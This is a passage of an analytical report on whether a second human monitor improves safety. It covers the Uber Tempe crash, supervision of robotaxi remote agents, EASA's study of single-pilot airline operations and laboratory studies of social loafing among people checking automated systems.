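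After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, changing her walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

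There is reason to treat these numbers carefully, because Volvo was assessing its own product and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the car's system failed to recognise what she was and where she was going. A simulation with perfect sensing leaves little room for Volvo's system to make a similar mistake.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. City Safety could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist when it was travelling at up to 43 mph. The car was travelling slightly faster than that, and slowing it to below 10 mph would have required a reduction of more than 33 mph.

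A physical test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. With its automatic braking on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would very likely have made the crash less severe and may well have prevented it, although readers should not take 17 in 20 as the probability.

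### What a second person might have done

To stop before reaching Herzberg, the car had to start braking at full force about 1.1 seconds before impact. If City Safety had sounded its warning but not braked, the operator would have had about 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. Earlier in the trip, she had taken three seconds to assume control after the self-driving system alerted her that it was disengaging. That was a routine event and she might have reacted faster in an emergency, but a warning alone could easily have come too late, whereas automatic braking required no action from her.

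A tagger would have had to notice Herzberg, realise that neither the car nor the driver was responding, and shout. If that took a second and a half from the moment the car left the curve, the shout would have come at about the same time as Volvo's warning, and the driver would still have had to react. A tagger who was looking at the laptop might not have shouted at all.

A second operator would have had a better chance to help earlier in the evening. The driver had a programme playing on her phone for the whole 39 minutes on public roads, which would have been hard to hide from someone in the next seat. A colleague could have told her to put the phone away or reported her after the shift. The NTSB saw the second operator both as someone who could spot a hazard and as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

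It concluded that removing this person had reduced the safety redundancy in the car. This is a reasonable inference from the two jobs, but nobody compared crashes, phone use or missed hazards in cars with one operator and cars with two. Both operators would also have known that the fleet had travelled this route about 50,000 times, which could have made them both complacent, and social loafing could have affected them too. The evidence that losing automatic braking mattered is therefore stronger than the evidence that losing the second operator did.

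### After the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It again put two people in each car, but changed their roles. The person in the passenger seat now had explicit instructions to act as a redundant monitor as well as tag events, and the person in the driver's seat no longer had to tag anything. Uber also trained them to communicate with each other.

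A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Such a system is more useful for catching a habit early than for warning a driver at the last moment. On the night of the crash, a chime during the final glance might have left the operator only two or three seconds to react. The 26.5-second glance on the first loop would have triggered both the chime and the report more than 23 minutes before the crash.

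Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking active, after changing the frequency of its own radars and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The NTSB considered that using a second operator and gaze monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight. Because Uber made so many changes at once, including lowering the speed, no one could tell from its later safety record how much the second operator contributed.

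The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in March 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They were still considering charges against the operator that November, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

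### Supervision of automated cars in 2026

Developers still use on-board operators for testing. California adopted new rules in April 2026, which the state's motor vehicle department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars. Each stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles. By comparison, 50,000 trips around the Tempe loop come to about 560,000 miles. A fleet can evidently pass California's threshold many times over before it meets a rare but fatal situation.

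Commercial robotaxis increasingly carry no safety driver. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 8,000 vehicles in roughly 20 cities after the fleet more than doubled in 2025. Robotaxi companies employ remote workers to help when a car cannot proceed or its software cannot reliably determine what to do.

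These workers mostly do not monitor cars as the Tempe operator did. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents do not watch its cars continuously. They answer requests from the car's software, which can accept or reject their advice. An agent therefore sees only the cases the software flags. Uber's software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a request for help to be useful.

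A more recent collision shows the same limit. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at a time, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) cites figures for two Chinese companies from a newsletter that follows their earnings calls. WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony AI had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still had only three vehicles per operator.

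These ratios overstate how many moving cars each person covers, since part of a fleet is always parked. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, that would be 17 moving cars per agent. Even this number reflects how seldom the cars need help, and how quickly agents can provide it, more than how well anyone is watching them.

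Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how often their remote agents intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The companies that gave average one-way communication delays reported 80 to 300 milliseconds. Such a delay matters little while a car waits at the roadside for advice, but more when someone is steering it remotely, which Tesla allows its staff to do at up to 10 mph. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes the company describing remote control as "a redundancy measure in rare cases", for use after all other options have failed. Futurism also relays a January report that Tesla seemed to have people following its robotaxis in other cars. If so, those people were watching continuously from outside the vehicle.

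An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 gives reason to doubt companies' assurances to Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, the NTSB reports. The human check had overridden the software's correct decision to stop, though no crash occurred. Markey's office suggested that the agent might have lacked an American driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. But the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the error.

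## Whether an airliner can be flown by one pilot

The second pilot of an airliner has a duty to monitor, unlike Uber's event tagger, who had no duty to watch the road. At any moment, one of the two pilots is the *pilot flying*, who controls the aircraft's path, mostly through the autopilot. The other is the *pilot monitoring*, who usually talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists and watches both the instruments and the pilot flying. The captain can take either role.

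The two pilots also *cross-check* each other. If the pilot flying sets a new altitude, the pilot monitoring confirms the number on the display. If an engine catches fire, the pilot monitoring confirms that the other's hand is on the switch for the burning engine, because shutting down the healthy one could be fatal. Cross-checking can stop an error before it takes effect, but it isn't independent, because both pilots look at the same displays and hear each other's reasoning.

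According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have asked the agency to consider two ways of relaxing this requirement.

### One pilot for part of the flight, or for all of it

In *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Very long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay on duty while the others rest, and eMCO could make some of those extra pilots unnecessary. In *single-pilot operations* (SiPO), one pilot would fly from take-off to landing with no other pilot on board.

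EASA commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and single-pilot operations (SiPO) from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which worked with its German counterpart, and published the results in June 2025. Zon and Roelen (2025) summarise the eMCO findings in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* and point out that pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under existing guidance, one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and must wait 20 minutes after waking before taking control. The eMCO rest would last 120 to 150 minutes.

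SiPO also has a precedent in small business jets. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, note that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because a crash kills fewer people. For airliners, they discuss replacing the second pilot with a trained member of the cabin crew, with automation, or with an operator on the ground. A ground operator assigned to one flight throughout would not reduce staffing. One who supervised several flights would have to handle a sudden emergency after long quiet periods, using a radio link that could fail or be attacked.

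If a lone pilot collapsed just after take-off, the aircraft's automation would have to detect it almost at once, then choose an airport, fly there and land. An aircraft that can do this hardly needs a pilot for ordinary flying. The pilot would mostly monitor the automation and make decisions only in situations its designers had not foreseen, a job Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

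*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports two experiments, the larger of which took place in Munich in September 2024. Nine two-pilot crews each made two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator. On both flights, the captain left the cockpit to "rest" and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong. The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and the researchers brought them back two or three minutes after the other pilot called. For 15 minutes after the call, the captains were supposed to observe without acting or joining in decisions, to allow for the grogginess of a real awakening.

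The researchers filmed the crews, interviewed them afterwards and asked them to rate their workload and situation awareness. No crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots on duty throughout, so the experiment could show hazards of flying alone, but not whether they were worse than with a normal crew.

On the first flight, from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a sick passenger got worse, recovered, and then got worse again. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. One pilot decided on his own to divert to Lisbon and overlooked the closure. He noticed it only after the captain had returned, and the crew then chose Faro. The mistake would have added only a few minutes of flying, but it could have mattered much more on a flight short of fuel.

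Zon and Roelen treat this case as a sign of how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are, but the details suggest that the second pilot helped less than their summary implies. The returning captain had himself asked for radar guidance to Lisbon, and the pilot flying recognised the error while explaining his decision in the handover briefing. In another crew, the captain had returned early but also chose Lisbon at first because he had missed the notice. Having to explain a decision to someone seems to have helped more than having a second pilot look at the situation afresh. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that a lone pilot could explain the problem aloud to a rubber duck.

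Across the 18 flights, pilots chose a diversion airport without the captain eight times, and the crew later changed four of those choices. Two of the four changes replaced a nearer airport with London, which suited an aircraft needing a long runway but was about an hour further away, so not every change corrected an error.

The second scenario, over the North Atlantic, began with the failure of one hydraulic system. A second failed as the captain sat down again. For the period before the captain resumed duty, the pilots flying rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. The ratings varied widely, with two of the nine pilots giving a 10 and two giving a 0. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure. He noticed because the aircraft set off another warning, which provided the cross-check that a second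 pilot normally would.

### Deciding when to wake the colleague

A sleeping pilot can check only what the pilot flying wakes them for, so they cannot catch a problem that the pilot flying misses. A review has the same weakness when the second checker sees only the cases the first has flagged.

In the hydraulic scenario this caused little trouble, because the written procedure listed the first warning as a reason to call the captain, and all nine pilots did so within a few minutes. The illness gave no such clear signal. Four pilots called after the first or second message from the cabin, but five waited for the fourth, when a doctor on board was asking for an immediate landing. Pilots who called early tended to have less work to do alone. Several participants said that in real operations they would hesitate to wake a captain for something that might be trivial, and even more so if ending the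 captain's rest meant the flight could no longer legally reach its destination.

Returning captains also found it hard to sit and watch. Five of the nine in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one broke the 15-minute rule, for instance by starting to calculate landing distances. The rule must have felt more artificial because they had not been asleep, but they were also legally responsible for the flight, so an airline could hardly count on a captain to stay out of a real emergency for 15 minutes.

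The captains were surprisingly confident when they returned. In the medical scenario, they rated their situation awareness, or how well they thought they understood the situation, at a median of 49.6 on a scale from 4 to 70 for the period just after they came back. The pilots who had been there all along rated theirs at 39.0 for the time before the captain resumed duty. In interviews, pilots said the A350's status pages made it easy to see what had failed, but some captains said they could not see what their colleague had already done about it.

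### Four minutes after waking

In the other experiment, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, 2025) tested five crews in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. They had planned to test ten crews twice each but could not recruit enough. The crews arrived at three in the morning, and the first officer slept in the cockpit while the captain flew.

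*Sleep inertia* is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. To measure its effect, the researchers had three captains wake their first officers early and started an engine fire about four minutes later. The other two crews finished the rest period as planned and faced the same fire about an hour after the first officer woke.

| Average time from fire warning to action | Awake about an hour (2 crews) | Just woken (3 crews) |
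|---|---|---|
| Engine to idle | 0.9 min | 0.5 min |
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The urgent steps took about as long in both groups. The gap in the last row, for clearing the warning, comes largely from one crew that needed 11 minutes, and that step is not urgent. However, the times measure the crew as a whole, so an alert captain can hide the condition of a groggy colleague. One of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work, but the crew's times do not show that it had lost its second monitor.

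The two woken pilots whose sleep the researchers managed to record had also woken from light sleep, whereas people usually feel worst after waking from deep sleep. Earlier research reviewed by Zon and Roelen found impairment lasting up to 35 minutes, more than twice the recovery time in the A350 experiment. They add that people judge their own grogginess poorly, which is a problem if the pilot has to decide when to rejoin the crew.

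Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start and a ban on caffeine probably made the fatigue worse than on a normal flight. But night flights are where an airline would want to use eMCO, and the pilot on duty may be nearly as sleepy as the one who is resting.

Some emergencies leave no time for recovery. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

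### When a pilot collapses

Pilots learn to watch each other for signs of illness. In a 1971 simulation that Zon and Roelen cite, crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The average was 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen propose this as the standard that any replacement for the second pilot should meet.

Researchers found no equipment that reliably detects when a pilot is incapacitated. Cameras can track how far a pilot's eyelids have closed, but sunglasses and changing light may confuse them. Software can check for illogical commands, but a pilot in cruise may not need to touch the controls for a long time. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes. If the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, and the crew member might still miss subtle signs. Cargo flights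 often have no cabin crew.

Zon and Roelen put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation in airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about 1 in a million, but do not say whether this is per hour, per flight or per year. It is most likely per hour, because that would match the "1% rule" used by aviation doctors, which allows a pilot to fly in a two-person crew if the yearly risk of incapacitation is no more than 1 percent. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, a 1 percent risk is about 1.1 in a million per hour.

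The rule relies on the colleague to make this risk acceptable. In its usual derivation, take-off and landing make up a tenth of flying time, and the second pilot fails to take over in one of every hundred incapacitations during those phases. At other times the second pilot always recovers the aircraft. The risk of a fatal accident is then

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

*eMCO Medical Considerations* (2025), a medical article hosted by the American pilots' union ALPA, credits the second pilot with reducing the risk that a pilot's incapacitation causes a crash by a factor of 1,000. If every undetected incapacitation led to a crash, a system that detects the problem and wakes the resting pilot could fail only once in a thousand cases to provide the same protection. That limit is too strict for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other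 rests, because an airliner in cruise can fly safely on autopilot for a while with nobody watching, and the resting pilot will eventually return. The danger is that a second problem arises before then. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), there is no second pilot to return, so the strict limit is closer to correct.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report that American records from the 1980s include 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely each time. These figures may exaggerate the benefit of a second pilot, because a lone pilot who fell ill and recovered might never have entered the accident records. Those aircraft also had nothing like today's automatic landing systems.

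In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing partial incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, roughly 2,000 times the rate of sudden collapse. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary tiredness. Even so, they suggest that much of the second pilot's role in guarding against incapacitation is noticing when a colleague is drowsy or confused, which is also what existing sensors do worst.

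### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen conclude that equivalent safety between eMCO and normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main reasons are incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia. They also mention toilet breaks, which healthy pilots take a little more than every two hours and a pilot alone at the controls cannot take. In the SiPO report, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck similarly conclude that several significant problems need solving before one pilot could match the safety of two.

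EASA words the result more carefully, saying that equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with the current cockpit design and within the limits of the research. The study did not find that eMCO would cause more accidents, and with 14 crews in total it was too small to find out. A mistake that happens on one flight in ten has a 39 percent chance of never appearing among nine crews. The result still matters because the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove a safeguard, and they have not met it.

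The manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support the handover between pilots, but did not supply details. The researchers therefore tested the proposal largely without the technology that is supposed to make it safe. The manufacturers might have come closer to making their case if they had told the researchers more.

### Who wants the change

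Manufacturers argue that automation now handles much of what the second pilot used to do. Modern airliners can descend by themselves after losing cabin pressure and avoid other aircraft automatically. In a 2022 presentation that Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite, Airbus said its eMCO designs would manage drowsiness and incapacitation, reduce workload and help the pilot deal with failures. Several of the A350 pilots gave this argument some support, saying that the double hydraulic failure was manageable because the aircraft was so highly automated, and that it would have been much harder in an A320 or A330.

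Manufacturers would benefit commercially from an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long flights, but the savings are less certain. Zon and Roelen found almost no economic benefit, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are, and airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. The main savings would come from letting two pilots fly routes that now need three.

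Pilot unions argue that no machine can yet replace a colleague who notices odd behaviour, questions a decision and takes over when necessary. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that their international federation, IFALPA, called the study a validation of its concerns and warned against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". The federation was right if it meant that its concerns had survived scrutiny, but the study did not prove them. Unions also have jobs to protect, though their members would be on board if the change went wrong.

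The interests of manufacturers and pilots both affect the evidence, but they do not settle whether one pilot can fly an airliner. The manufacturers control the technical details, and most of the fatigue and workload ratings came from pilots, whose profession has a stake in the answer.

### When two pilots miss the same thing

Two pilots are not always a strong check. On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios took off from Larnaca for Athens with its pressurisation switch set to manual, where a maintenance engineer had left it after a test. According to the Greek investigators, the crew missed the setting during the preflight procedure and two later checklists. As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned of the thin air in the cabin. The pilots mistook it for the warning of a wrong take-off setting, which uses the same horn on the ground. Both lost consciousness, and the aircraft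 flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

The two pilots depended on the same switch, heard the same ambiguous horn and eventually both ran short of oxygen. The 1% rule assumes a healthy colleague is available when a pilot collapses, which is reasonable for heart attacks but not for a loss of cabin pressure.

The A350 experiment produced a milder example. Three of the nine crews left the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft after touchdown, out of their landing calculations. This made every nearby runway appear too short, although the reversers were working and the crews had a red message to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews had forgotten the reversers or wanted a larger safety margin. If they forgot, both pilots in each of the three cockpits missed the same item. In a laboratory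 study by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were no better than individuals at catching an automated aid's errors.

These cases weaken the claim that a second pilot is an independent safeguard, but they do not show that one pilot is as good as two. Comparing them properly requires knowing how many errors a crew catches that a lone pilot would miss, and neither accident reports nor these experiments provide that number.

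### Germanwings and the empty seat

A second pilot can also guard against a colleague who means harm, but only while in the cockpit. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 went to the toilet. The co-pilot locked the reinforced door, set the autopilot to descend and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Three days later EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, including at least one qualified pilot. When a pilot left, a cabin crew member would usually come in. This person could not be expected to cross-check the flying, but could open the door, call for help or perhaps discourage an attempt. US airlines already followed a similar practice.

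In 2016 EASA replaced the recommendation with advice that each airline assess the risk of leaving a pilot alone and decide for itself. German airlines, including Germanwings's parent company Lufthansa, dropped the two-person requirement in 2017. Critics had argued that the requirement gave hijackers more chances, because the cockpit door was opened more often and for longer, and that it put people in the cockpit whom airlines had screened less thoroughly than pilots. A second person can therefore create a new risk while reducing another. No one could measure either effect well, because both kinds of attack are so rare.

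The relaxed advice covered absences of a few minutes. Under eMCO, a pilot could be alone behind the locked door for two and a half hours, and everyone on board would know roughly when. EASA lists protection against security threats among the conditions for allowing eMCO.

### The rules in late 2026

European regulators have not abandoned the idea of single-pilot airliners, but they now plan to improve the cockpit before considering a smaller crew. Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA had already said in its January 2025 safety plan that cockpits would have to change first. After the study, the agency said its rulemaking would concentrate on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, including a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and detect incapacitation. EASA will consider using this equipment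 to replace a pilot only if it proves its value in normal service.

As of late 2026, the official description of the rulemaking task still gives its aim as a framework for the safe introduction of eMCO, and two pilots are still required. Trying the equipment with a full crew is cautious, and it would also let airlines record which cases of drowsiness or error the system detected, which the second pilot noticed and which both missed, over far more flights than any simulator study could cover.

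## Two people checking the same machine

Laboratory experiments can make the comparison missing for airline crews by giving one person and a pair the same failures to find. A good experiment measures both how hard each person works and how many failures the pair catches together, because two people who relax may still catch more than one person working alone.

### Pilots and co-pilots

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt asked whether two-person crews are less prone to automation bias than individuals. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students used a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. An automated aid announced most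 of these events. In the pairs, a co-pilot helped watch for the events while working through 75 multiplication problems, but only the pilot could press the buttons.

Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number.

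The co-pilots had many potential misses to catch. In a companion experiment with 80 students working alone, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. But the crew experiment did not record how often each member looked at the gauges, so it can't show whether the co-pilots loafed, were busy with arithmetic or trusted the aid as much as the pilots did. It could also have missed a moderate benefit. Given the spread of the scores, it had about an even chance of detecting a true reduction of 0.7 missed events, or more than a third.

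Teaching students about errors beforehand helped more than adding a second person, but it only reduced how often they followed wrong instructions. Students who had learned about both this error and missing unannounced events followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to its messages.

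### Less checking in a simulated chemical plant

Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey (2007) measured effort directly by recording how often people checked an automated process. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, report that participants in that experiment checked significantly less if they believed a crewmate was watching the same process, and so ran a higher risk of missing failures. The 2007 experiment did not compare the combined performance of pairs with that of individuals. People working alone performed so well that a pair could hardly have done better.

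Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison with 36 people, nearly all of them students. An automated system reported the state of a chemical reaction and the action it would take. To check it, participants had to open two raw readings within a few seconds, while doing mental arithmetic and changing the fluid in a cooling system. Paired participants met their partners and knew that only their joint performance would count, but a partition separated them and they could not talk.

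In 144 trials over 48 minutes, people working alone made an average of 112 full checks. Each member of a pair made 85, or 25 percent fewer. At least one member of the pair checked the system in 125 trials, which was not significantly more than a person working alone. Pairs were ahead at first, but people working alone checked more as the session went on and nearly caught up.

The second person may still have helped. Pairs left 19 trials unchecked, compared with 32 for individuals. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in checks runs from 6 fewer to 31 more for pairs, so the experiment is compatible with a slight loss or a large gain. The system never failed, so these figures measure checking but not detection of failures.

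The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included automation failures. Participants who expected only their team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined performance was no better than that of a single person.

Social loafing is more likely to cancel the benefit of a second person when individuals are already good at the job. With a 25 percent loss, if someone working alone finds 60 percent of failures, two people will each find 45 percent and together find 70 percent, provided their misses are independent. Under the same assumption, if someone working alone finds 89 percent, two people will each find 67 percent and together find 89 percent, so the second person adds nothing.

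### One person after another

When one person checks after another, researchers call the check *blinded* if the second person does not see the first one's verdict. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In the blinded experiment, neither the first nor the second checkers reduced their effort. In the unblinded experiment, the first checkers kept up their effort, but the second, who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, checked much less and did not use the time they saved to work harder on their other tasks.

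Compared with people working alone, the second checkers also missed more of the defects that the first had overlooked. Pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals in both experiments. A second check can therefore be worthwhile even when following a colleague makes the checker less careful.

People loafed in the simulated plant but not in the blinded sequential checks, and the reason is not obvious. Both kinds of experiment gave participants competing tasks and kept them from seeing a partner's verdict. People may feel freer to skip a check when they know a colleague is checking at the same time, but none of these experiments varied only the timing.

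Cymek's 2024 study removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 mammogram-like images for the letter E, which they had to distinguish from an F. The images stayed blurred except where the participant moved the mouse, so the computer could record how long people searched and how much of each image they uncovered. Only one image in ten contained an E.

The first experiment, with 60 people, used blinded checks. Paired participants searched for as long as people working alone. In the second, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but were set by a program. The marks identified every target in the first three quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the last quarter. The table compares both experiments with the 2016 one.

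| Experiment | What it counted | One person alone | Members of a pair | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, watching at the same time | Full checks, of 144 | 112 | 85 each | 125 |
| Image search, blinded | Targets found, of 9 per quarter | 3.6 | First 4.5, second 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Image search, unblinded | Targets found, of 9 in the last quarter | 3.2 | First 4.0, second 3.1 | 6.1 |

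In the blinded search, pairs found 71 percent of the targets and individuals found 40 percent. Two independent inspectors who each found 40 percent would together have found 64 percent. The pairs exceeded this because their members did slightly better than the individuals, though that difference could be due to chance. Two independent inspectors with the members' own detection rates would have found about 73 percent, so the correlation r between the members' misses was only about 0.07, close to what engineers call low dependence.

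That is probably close to the lowest value a real pair could achieve. The participants' computers were not connected, and Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining the scores of people who believed they had a partner. Their misses could be related because some targets were harder to see, but not because one inspector had influenced the other. The pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals, 3.0 compared with 1.6 over the whole session, though both numbers are tiny for 320 images.

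In the unblinded search, first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image and second inspectors 7.0, compared with 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. Second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms than either of the other groups.

Cymek concludes that pairs kept a clear advantage even so, but the combined score of 6.1 comes from an artificial pairing. It adds the second inspectors' finds to those of real first inspectors, whose marks they never saw. The second inspectors' actual partner had suddenly stopped finding anything, so the pair caught only what the second inspector found, 3.1 of nine targets, about the same as one person alone. The second inspectors were still a reasonable backup when their partner failed, but the experiment doesn't show how many targets a real unblinded pair would find.

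### When the first checker is a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first inspector with a robot. They had 42 students search images of 320 circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked for defects. These students had watched the arm move from board to board and could hear it as they worked, but the researchers had scripted its verdicts. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five of the 24 defects in the last quarter.

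Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups uncovered the same share of the boards, took the same time and reported the same effort. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that people who trusted the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but thought less about what they saw. If so, counting checks can overstate how carefully a person is monitoring.

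The evidence for this is fairly weak. The result depends on five defects, and the reported significance level seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about a 7 percent chance of a difference this large if the robot had no effect.

The human-robot team did much better than the students' individual results suggest. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who left its marks in place and found 3.3 more would have brought the total to about 94. Students working alone found about 80 percent, or 77. Because of reduced attention, the team missed about one more defect in 96, which only the person could have caught.

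This experiment also makes it hard to separate social loafing from automation complacency. A student who pays less attention because a robot seldom misses anything fits both descriptions. A person who oversees a machine alone may therefore already behave like the second inspector in a pair.

### Who will know if I miss something

Social loafing tends to increase when nobody can tell who did what. To test whether individual evaluation would prevent it, Cymek told some of the pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* that each member would get feedback on their own performance after the experiment. Each member's checking and detection were then similar to those of someone working alone, and together the pairs found more failures than individuals did. This is the clearest evidence that a design change can restore the benefit of a second monitor.

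Participants only had to expect the feedback, and the experiment did not test whether the effect of that expectation lasts for months. An employer would also struggle to base feedback on real failures if the machine fails only once in several years. Records of when each person checked the machine would provide more data, but the robot experiment suggests that someone can complete a check without paying much attention.

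Accountability seems to work less well when people are only told they are accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But those pilots may have been conscientious people who would have checked anyway.

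A partner's performance also matters. Cymek cites experiments in which people worked harder to make up for a weak partner, an effect called *social compensation*. Cymek also describes an experiment in which people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the colleague was less reliable.

A partner's reputation seems to affect second inspectors less than the errors they see the partner make. In a simulated ultrasonic inspection of copper parts, researchers told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced. The partner found only 66 percent of the flaws, and the inspectors who were told this found as many flaws as those who were not. People apparently adjust to the errors they see. A second checker is therefore most likely to relax when the first checker is good, because there are few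 missed errors to remind them that errors occur.

### From the laboratory to the ward

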